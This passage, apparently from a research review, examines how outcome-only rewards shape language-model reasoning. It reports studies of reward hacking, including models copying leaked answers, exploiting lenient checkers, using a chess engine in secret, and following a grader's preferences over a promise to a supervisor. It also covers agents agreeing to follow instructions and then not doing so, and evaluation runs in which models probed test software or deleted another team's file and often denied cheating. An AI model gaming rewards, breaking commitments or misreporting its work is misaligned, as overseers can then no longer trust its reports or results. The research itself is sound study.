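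Their result seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' first remedy, in which reasoning kept improving when reinforcement learning followed a few worked solutions. But the two groups measured different things, and Han and colleagues compared finished models whose developers had used different data at each stage, so it is too early to say whether answer rewards generally preserve good reasoning once a model has learned it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) adds some evidence that they don't. In models that process images as well as text, faithfulness generally declined during reinforcement learning and did not consistently rise and fall with accuracy.

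Another way to test faithfulness, described in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), is to insert a hint into the prompt that influences the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges that influence. Researchers don't have to reconstruct everything that happens inside the model, because they already know one thing that affected the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applied a test of this kind while training a model with hints that were reliable enough to be worth following. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints much more often as training went on, but it seldom mentioned them. Four modified training methods all made the model mention hints substantially more often, and one also made it noticeably more accurate when the hint was wrong.

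A reward based only on the final answer gives a model no credit for disclosing how it got that answer. In the running example, a model earns a reward of 1 whether it writes "the answer is in the prompt" or surrounds the copied number with algebra.

### Reasoning that people can read

People may find a model's reasoning hard to follow even when it is sound and the model relies on it. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the starting model's training on several languages, and observed it particularly when prompts involved more than one language. A chain of thought in two languages can be valid, so this is more a problem of readability than of logic.

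DeepSeek tested the effect of its language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training continued, whereas the language stayed stable with the reward. The model trained with the reward did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this loss as acceptable because people prefer reasoning they can read.

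The drop in accuracy was small, but it shows why developers can't count on answer rewards to keep reasoning readable. If a restriction on language makes right answers even slightly less common, a reward based only on answers will favor reasoning that breaks it. The experiment used a single small model, so the size of the effect could well be different in other models.

### When the answer depends on the reasoning

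Yu and colleagues also found a case in which rewarding answers improved everything they measured. When they trained the model on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, its CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and its SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the 40 other tasks, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't have learned the harder MATH problems without better intermediate reasoning.

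This fits the theory of Ran-Milo and colleagues, whose model can't find the end of a long chain without writing down points along the way. Rewarding answers constrains a model's reasoning when the model can't get the answers without it. Whether it can depends on the model as well as the task. A large model may solve an equation before it writes anything, while a small one needs several lines, so the same reward can constrain the small model's reasoning but not the large one's. In the running example, any model that can copy a number can get the leaked answers without reasoning.

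A model can also need to write out its steps without every step having to be valid. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a MATH problem, in which the task is to find the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), so its area is 4.5. After training, the model wrote a long and specific solution in which it described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. Its answer was still right, because a triangle of that size also has an area of 4.5.

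An error that happens to cancel out on one problem still earns the full reward there, so training reinforces it along with the rest of the solution. Training on a varied set should weaken a habit of mistaking squares for triangles, because that habit would give wrong answers on most other problems.

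## Shortcuts and unwanted actions that still earn the reward

Learning systems found ways to score without doing the intended task long before developers trained language models with outcome rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from 2016. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, and used the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

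The agent broke no rule, because nobody had told it to finish the race. But people can tell language models how to do a task and what is off limits, so a model that takes an unwanted shortcut may be breaking a rule, or it may be doing something the task left open. Clearer instructions can help when a model has misjudged what the user wants, but they won't help if it disregards instructions. An outcome-only reward is the same for the same output, whether or not the model broke a rule to produce it. In the running example, copying the leaked answer earns 1 even if the prompt says to ignore it.

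### Right answers without the intended work

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. They call a solution hacked if it has the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning that the problem is meant to test with a shortcut such as searching, guessing or recall. A solution that uses a different method from the reference solution doesn't count as hacked if the method is legitimate for the task.

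Two chemistry solutions illustrate the difference between testing a candidate answer and establishing it. One model, asked to identify a thallium salt, recalled thallium sulfate, checked that its proportion of metal matched the 81% given in the problem, and stopped without ruling out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). In a similar problem about another metal, a model established its answer by first deriving an equation from the data, then trying iron and using the equation to exclude the alternatives.

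To measure how common this is, the team had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions, and then built a panel of three language models to judge the rest by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. The results for the eleven models were:

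| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged as shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
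| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel's missed shortcuts outnumbered its false flags on 300 labeled solutions. But shortcuts were common in those solutions. If a model took shortcuts in only 10% of its solutions, a panel with the same error rates would flag about 21% of them. The true rates could well be lower than the reported ones for the models that take the fewest shortcuts.

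Differences between kinds of problem are probably more reliable. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the rate, which was only 16% on PHYBench, a very hard set of physics problems, but 42% on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula. Their suggestion is consistent with the running example, where guessing almost never works once the solutions have seven digits.

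Some of the flagged solutions are arguably fine. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model worked out that the primes had to be near 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaced the number theory the problem was supposed to test. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The prompt asked the model only to solve the problem step by step and show its reasoning.

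The team also tested what happens when the prompt does rule out shortcuts. They gave three of the models several versions of such an instruction, all of which allowed a model to say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously:

| Instruction | Right answers | Solutions flagged as shortcuts | Right answers without a shortcut | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
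| Explains that only a real derivation earns credit | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Also makes the model name its method first and certify each step | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Most of the shortcuts disappeared under the strictest instruction, so the models had mostly been taking shortcuts that the standard prompt didn't rule out. Under the strictest instruction, they mostly declined to answer and rarely found a proper derivation instead. The remaining 6.9% might be cases where the models broke the rules, but much of it could be false alarms by the panel.

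None of this shows that outcome-only rewards caused the shortcuts. Ren and colleagues conjecture that they did, since guessing and checking always beats giving up under such a reward, but they explicitly don't claim causality and ran no training experiment. Their comparison of successive versions shows no simple trend either. The share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but rose again to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. Developers change many things between versions, so almost anything in the training could have caused these differences.

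### Leaked answers and lenient checks

Researchers can test whether a loophole causes a model to take shortcuts by planting one and training one model with it and another without. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics and programming in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* In one version of the mathematics task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The programming tasks either included a solution in the prompt or had a checker that accepted any program containing the word "else".

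The models learned to use all of these loopholes. When the prompt stated the answer directly, a 7-billion-parameter model earned nearly the highest possible reward after a few training steps. Learning took longer when the prompt contained a small calculation instead, such as 3 × 3 + 3 in place of 12, but the final reward was about the same. The reasoning often looked normal. For example, some models trained with the lenient verifier worked through the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer.

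In the programming task with the leaked solution, the prompt told models not to cheat, and to say so if they used the solution. Models copied it anyway, breaking a rule rather than misunderstanding what the task allowed. The reward depended only on whether the program passed its tests, so following the instruction added nothing to the reward.

Since reading the reasoning often didn't reveal the shortcut, Wang, Joshi and colleagues measured how much of the reasoning a model needed. Like Yu and colleagues in their measure of causal importance, they cut off the chain of thought at several points and made the model answer immediately, but they tracked the reward instead of the probability of one particular answer:

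score = average, over the cutoff points, of the expected reward for answering there

A model scores 0.5 if its chance of giving the right answer jumps from 5% to 95% halfway through its algebra. It scores 0.95 if it copies the leaked answer and has a 95% chance from the first token. Wang, Joshi and colleagues flagged a response if it scored higher than the model's average before reinforcement learning.

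To find out which responses depended on a leaked answer, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when a method flags every shortcut and nothing else. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked mathematics answers, the truncation method reached an F1 score of nearly 1, while a much larger model that read the full reasoning leveled off at around 0.7. On leaked programming solutions, truncation scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. Truncation still scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the training problems contained a leak.

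A high score doesn't always indicate a shortcut, since a capable model may not need its written reasoning for an easy problem. The threshold also works well only if the starting model doesn't already use the loophole. In the running example, the model copies 10% of the time before training, which would raise the threshold and make later copying harder to detect.

### Guessing among a few options

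Some tasks have loopholes that nobody planted. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a blind guess is right 20% of the time, and when the guess is right, reinforcement learning rewards whatever reasoning came before it. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, using AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from the American law school admission test. When they trained a model on 1,000 of the questions, its accuracy on those questions rose sharply, but its accuracy on the test questions barely improved. Continuing training from an intermediate version lowered test accuracy from 45.6% to 44.3%.

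To detect lucky guesses, they calculated a "gradient fingerprint" for each response from the gradient that would make the response more likely. Calculating this gradient for a whole model takes a lot of computation, so they added a small set of adjustable weights to five layers, used only the gradient for those weights, and compressed it into a shorter list of numbers. The idea is that two responses can look equally reasonable but have different gradients if the model produced them in different ways.

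They then sorted the fingerprints into two groups and had a strong language model inspect 16 responses from each to decide which group contained the shortcuts. On AR-LSAT, the method had an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for truncating the reasoning and 0.4 for having a large model read it. These figures depend on GPT-5's judgments of whether the reasoning behind each right answer was sound. The fingerprint method also benefited from the 32 inspected responses, which the other two methods didn't use.

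The same team repeated the experiment with leaked answers and measured how much damage the leak did. They counted a response as truly correct only if the model was also right when the hint was wrong:

| How the team trained the model | Truly correct, mathematics | Truly correct, programming |
|---|---|---|
| No leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Leaked answers throughout | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Leaked answers, stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
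| Stopped early, then trained on responses selected by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |

On prompts with the right answer leaked, the mathematics model trained on leaks throughout scored 67.9%. Someone who looked only at the training reward would have thought it was the better model. A wrong hint might mislead a model that could solve the problems without one, so the low score of 5.7% doesn't by itself mean that the model had lost that ability. But Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that a model trained on leaked answers in a very similar setup also failed when they removed the hint.

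This experiment is the clearest evidence that an outcome-only reward can teach a shortcut at the expense of the intended skill. It varied whether the prompts contained leaked answers, and the model trained with the leaks ended up much worse at the real task. It did not measure how often real training data contain leaks this convenient.

### Ignoring instructions about the method

Agents have more opportunities for shortcuts, because users often care about what an agent does to reach a result. An auditor might tell an agent to open every file individually so that it doesn't miss anything. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) compared the log of models' tool calls with what the models said they would do, to test whether they follow such instructions.

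The main experiment used 50 files and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The models could read files one at a time or use a tool that handled many at once. Under the default wording, no model followed the instruction to read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do so and then used the batch tool.

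Compliance varied widely with the wording. When Shin added "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of sessions, but Llama complied in only 10% and GPT-4o never did. Mentioning a deadline raised Claude's compliance from 0% to 100%, even though a deadline would seem to be a reason to work faster. Under the default wording, the models complied after a single correction in all 30 sessions where Shin tried one. Removing the batch tools raised average compliance from 0% to about 75%.

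It's hard to say how many of the original failures involved breaking a rule. Shin describes the default wording as "check these files", and an agent given only that request could read them in a batch. But an agent that says it will read each file individually and then doesn't has broken its own commitment, even if the request didn't require individual reading.

A batch tool can't explain every failure. In another task, which had no batch tool, the agent had to scan documents for personal data, mask it and only then analyze them. The models failed to follow this procedure in 96% of sessions, but they complied 97% of the time when asked to record a reason for each decision. Shin's explanation is that training rewards detailed explanations but not doing steps in the right order. That's plausible, but apart from a small fine-tuning pilot, the experiments varied the prompts and tools, not the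 training.

Shin also presents a theorem that is supposed to show that such gaps are inevitable. Let *y* be the text a model produces, *b* its behavior, and *R*(*y*) a reward that depends only on the text. The user's benefit *U* depends on the behavior. The theorem states that for any policy with the highest possible reward, if *b* varies under that policy, there is another policy with the same reward and a higher *U*. From this, Shin concludes that the expected compliance gap is positive, where

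compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model agrees − share in which it complies

The first part is a version of the flat optimum that Dymetman describes, applied to behavior instead of the unseen path. As stated, it needs a further assumption, because an agent that always reads the files individually but in a random order varies its behavior, yet no other policy would serve this user better.

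The conclusion about the gap doesn't follow even with that assumption. Among the policies with the highest reward, some promise to follow the instruction and do, some promise and don't, and others might follow it without promising, which would make the gap negative. The theorem doesn't determine which of these policies training will produce. It also assumes that the reward depends only on text, which fits chat training better than agent training, where the reward often depends on the state the agent leaves behind.

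A second theorem shows that readers cannot recover any part of the behavior that the text carries no information about. It doesn't establish how much information the text carries, but in Shin's test the text revealed little. The majority vote of nine people who read only the outputs missed all 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Language models did somewhat better, classifying 40% to 53% of sessions correctly on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three categories. Automatic scoring of the tool logs was right at least 95% of the time, so a developer who cares how an output was produced has a good reason to check the logs.

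### Cheating or an open instruction?

Chess is a common test of whether models cheat, because an ordinary language model has little chance of beating a strong chess program. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* reports that o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often hacked the test when told to win against a chess engine. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the model could reasonably think it was allowed to do.

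Hoang (2026) examined that question in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* by repeating another researcher's chess test on Astra, an OpenAI model. Astra was told that the test was an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The environment also contained Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

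Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a file that defined them as what the model could work out with its own knowledge and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or forbid any tools. Astra read it at the start of all five games, never used the engine, and lost every time. To find a shorter fix, Hoang tried 41 other configurations and ran the five most promising ones ten times each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to 1 game in 10.

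Zero uses in five games would still be fairly likely if the true rate of engine use were 20% or 30%. But three other short definitions also led to no engine use in ten games each, so the effect of the wording is hard to doubt.

Hoang argues that the original result may show a failure to infer an unstated rule, which is different from knowingly breaking one. Developers train models like Astra to use tools, so a model might count the tools in its environment as part of its ability. Nothing in the prompt ruled this out, and the task was to beat the best chess programs, which no language model is likely to manage alone.

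There are good reasons to be less charitable. A test of chess ability normally requires the player to choose the moves, as Hoang acknowledges, and a model that has learned the rules of chess has presumably learned that too. The model also did not mention the engine in its final output. Nobody had asked it to report its methods, but a player who thought the engine was allowed would have no particular reason to leave it out.

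The experiment can't settle which interpretation is right, because a clear definition would stop a model that had misunderstood the task but might equally stop one that understood the intention and exploited the loose wording. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by showing another copy of the model the original prompt and asking whether using an engine would be acceptable. If it reliably answered no, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation.

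The difference may matter less to someone who has to rely on the model. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long points out that Hoang could try many phrasings and see which worked, but a user needs to know in advance that the model will do what they mean. Training on an outcome-only reward doesn't teach a model to ask about an ambiguous instruction or choose the more restrained reading. In this test, a win with the engine scored 1 and an honest loss scored 0, so training on such games would favor using the engine under either interpretation.

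### Working out what the grader wants

When the scoring agrees with what the developers want, a model that works out what will earn a high score and does that can be impossible to tell apart from one that wants to do the task properly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They changed what a model believed about its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and observed whether its behavior changed too.

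They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then received a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. The team used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize it as a test.

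They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

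The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The 87% in the late version was also close to the rate before any training on documents, so this model may have assumed by default that completing the task was what counted. Its chain of thought often made the choice explicit, so its behavior is harder to explain as a misunderstanding than the behavior in the chess games.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences about programming style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the model's choices changed comparatively little. The team also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat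 on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 results come from intermediate versions in a single run, not a released product. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than others. The team also didn't compare different kinds of reward, so the experiment doesn't show that outcome-only rewards caused the trend. A model whose reasoning is graded could just as well learn to work out what the grader rewards.

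Learning to exploit a reward may affect a model's behavior in other situations. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. They say that "inoculation prompting" can partly prevent this. The technique changes the training prompt to request or allow the shortcut, so the model still learns to take it but no longer disobeys instructions by doing so. Whether a shortcut is permitted may therefore affect what the model learns from taking it, as well as how people judge it.

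Not all reinforcement learning has this effect. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes a study of metagaming, which is a model's reasoning about how others test or score it. The study reran some of the Anthropic evaluations and found no misaligned behavior. Successful reward hacking had remained very rare in the model's training, so the model may have had little to carry over.

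### Cheating rates of current models

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated at least some of the time. Most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In these tasks, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The institute counted it as cheating if a model went beyond the scope of the task or broke the rules of the test, for example by searching the internet for a solution, attacking a system that wasn't a target, or probing the evaluation software. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report, gives the share of runs in which each model attempted it:

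| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The institute said that this behavior doesn't imply an intention to deceive and that it depends heavily on how a model was trained. Neither asking the models nor analyzing their chains of thought caught every case.

Newer models cheat less on some tests, perhaps partly because they recognize the tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, in about 30%. In one task where Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, adding a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring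 agent behavior cut the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 also suspects a test when nobody tells it, it could cheat more in ordinary use than its scores suggest.

The most recent rates come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

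Given such a large range, current training methods probably don't make frequent cheating unavoidable, though the results don't show what the developers did differently. The rates also depend on what a test counts as cheating. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate on these scenarios doesn't rule out other unwanted shortcuts, since an Astra model used the chess engine in all 20 of Hoang's games until the prompt made clear whose ability was being tested.

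## How this relates to Goodhart's law and reward hacking

An outcome-only reward is a proxy reward whenever the true objective, meaning everything the designers want, also depends on how the output is produced. Goodhart's law is then a reason to worry about training on that reward, but training on a proxy does not always cause harm.

### When the reward is only a proxy

Let *v*(*x*, *z*, *y*) be what an attempt is really worth to the designers. The average worth of a policy's attempts at a task, its true value, is

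true value = Σ over *y* of π(*y* | *x*) · *V*(*x*, *y*)

where *V*(*x*, *y*) is the average worth of the attempts that end in output *y*. An outcome-only reward can make high-scoring outputs more common, but it doesn't depend on the paths that determine *V*. Designers could set the reward for each output equal to *V* for the starting model. That reward would stop being accurate as soon as training changed the paths behind the outputs.

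None of this matters if every path to an output is equally good. Someone who needs the prime factors of a large number can check them by multiplying, and may not care whether the model found them through number theory or trial and error. In that case, a correct verifier rewards exactly what the designers want.

In other tasks, the path matters but doesn't affect the reward. Suppose algebra, guessing and copying all succeeded 80% of the time in the running example. The average reward would be 0.8 for any mix of the three, so the reward would neither cause nor prevent a change in the mix. The mix would depend on the model's starting habits, the training algorithm and chance, and the true value could drift up or down.

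Outcome-only rewards are harmful when the better procedure earns less reward, because training then selects against it. When answers have leaked, training favors copying them over doing the algebra, which fails half the time while copying never does. Training would likewise favor reading private messages if that helped an agent that arranges meetings find a free slot.

The better procedure can also earn more reward. For example, when the answers are seven-digit numbers and haven't been leaked, a model earns more by doing the algebra than by guessing. Training then favors the better procedure, even though the reward is still formally a proxy.

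### The true value in the running example

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 if the model derived it, 0.5 if it guessed and checked, and 0 if it copied, while a wrong answer is worth nothing. These numbers express one possible view of what the designers want. For someone who wanted only the answers, every right answer would be worth 1 and the reward would be exact. With the numbers chosen here, the starting model has a true value of

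0.30 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.42

What training does to this number depends on whether the model can learn each successful path separately or can only change how often it picks each procedure:

| | Average reward | Average worth of a right answer | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Learns individual successful paths | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Only shifts between procedures, 1 round | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
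| 4 rounds | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 10 rounds | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 rounds | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Apart from rounding, the true value is the average reward times the average worth of a right answer. Both kinds of training raise the average reward. Learning individual paths doesn't change the average worth of a right answer, but shifting between procedures reduces it to almost zero. A developer who saw only an average reward of 0.99 couldn't tell whether the true value was about 0.65 or about 0.01.

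The Price equation explains how one reward can have both effects. If the trait is an attempt's worth, the change in true value after one round is the covariance between that worth and how strongly training reinforces the attempt. When training reinforces each attempt according to its own reward, this change equals the covariance between reward and worth across attempts, divided by the average reward. The covariance between reward and worth is positive, at +0.151, because wrong answers have neither. The average reward is 0.64, so the true value rises by 0.236, from 0.42 to 0.66.

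When training can only reinforce whole procedures, what counts is how the averages for the procedures compare:

| Procedure | Average reward per attempt | Average worth per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Derive the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guess and check | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Copy the leaked answer | 1.0 | 0 |

Here the order is reversed, and the covariance is −0.023. Dividing by 0.64 gives a loss of 0.036 in the first round. So the procedures that produce the most right answers are worth the least, even though right answers are worth more than wrong ones.

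For this second kind of model, a KL penalty can limit the loss of true value but can't turn it into a gain. At the optimum, the true value is about 0.39 for β = 1 and 0.13 for β = 0.1, both below the starting model's 0.42. Getting better at algebra helps much more. In the variant where algebra's failure rate halves after every round, the true value is about 0.61 after ten rounds.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

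In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. Researchers have since extended the law to many kinds of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

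This happens in the example, where the correlation between reward and true value is about 0.74 across the starting model's attempts and 0.11 after ten rounds of shifting between procedures. But a lost correlation doesn't always mean harm. Once a model has learned to produce only successful paths, its reward is always 1 and can't correlate with anything, even though its true value has risen.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. In the example, the gap for a single attempt is at most 1, so the harm comes from copying becoming common rather than from rare, enormous errors.

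Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which often occur together. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise, and the goal improves by less than the proxy. For example, if the goal and the noise vary equally, cases that score 2 points above average on the proxy will on average be only 1 point above average on the goal.

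The model that learns individual successful paths fits this pattern. Its reward rises by 0.36 and its true value by 0.24. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for the noise. In the example, that means counting a right answer from the starting model as 0.66 instead of 1. This would fix the developers' estimate of how good the model is, but it wouldn't change the training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and every advantage would stay the same.

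In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to conditions where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, whose relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The model that only shifts between procedures fits this description. Algebra produces 47% of its right answers before training and about 0.2% after ten rounds, so someone who inspected a sample of right answers at the start would have learned very little about the trained model.

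Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a model doesn't become more informative just by learning to write longer answers. Copying the leaked answer is also causal Goodhart, because the model gets the right answer without doing the algebra that normally produces it.

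Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Whether a model that copies answers is an adversary in this sense depends on why it copies. If training has merely strengthened a habit of repeating numbers from the prompt, the model needn't have a goal that conflicts with the designers'. A model that works out what its grader rewards and acts on that, as the later version of o3 often did, is closer to an adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its analysis because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough for it, and warned that its results might no longer hold once models were.

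### Pairs of rewards that can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimize a proxy. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, if *J*₁ and *J*₂ are a policy's expected scores under the two functions, there are policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

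The pair is unhackable if no such policies exist. Improving one score can then never make the other worse.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans houses. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes safe, however. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the reward never reverses the owner's ranking.

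Once the robot can choose at random, the reward is no longer safe because it can favor a worse robot. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1, and the owner values its work at 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9, but the owner values its work at 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy in it can change all its probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same is true if we consider only policies whose reward is close to the highest, because these also contain an open set. But for any finite set of policies that behave in at least two different ways, there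 is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the original does nor gives them all the same score.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend on the current state and action. It applies to language models if their responses have a maximum length and the state includes everything written so far. A reward for right answers and an objective that values algebra then rank policies differently, so the pair is hackable.

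For outcome-only rewards, a simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. A policy that derives every answer correctly and one that copies every answer both score 1. If the policy that derives its answers instead fails 1% of the time, its score and true value are both 0.99, while the copying policy still scores 1 and has a true value of 0. Whenever two policies have the same reward but different true values, a small loss of reward for the better one is enough to produce a wrong ranking. A real network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent might not contain an open set. This argument still applies in that case, provided the network can represent both the copying policy and the one that occasionally fails.

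Hackability is a weak criterion, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a single badly ranked pair is enough to meet it, and training may never encounter that pair. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that neglects the dishes and solves climate change instead. In the running example, the starting model and the model after ten rounds of shifting are a badly ranked pair, because reward rises from 0.64 to 0.95 while true value falls from 0.42 to 0.10. The starting model and the model that has learned individual successful paths are not a badly ranked pair. Both comparisons use the same two reward functions, so a developer can't predict which result to expect from hackability alone.

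### Comparing the trained policy with the one before

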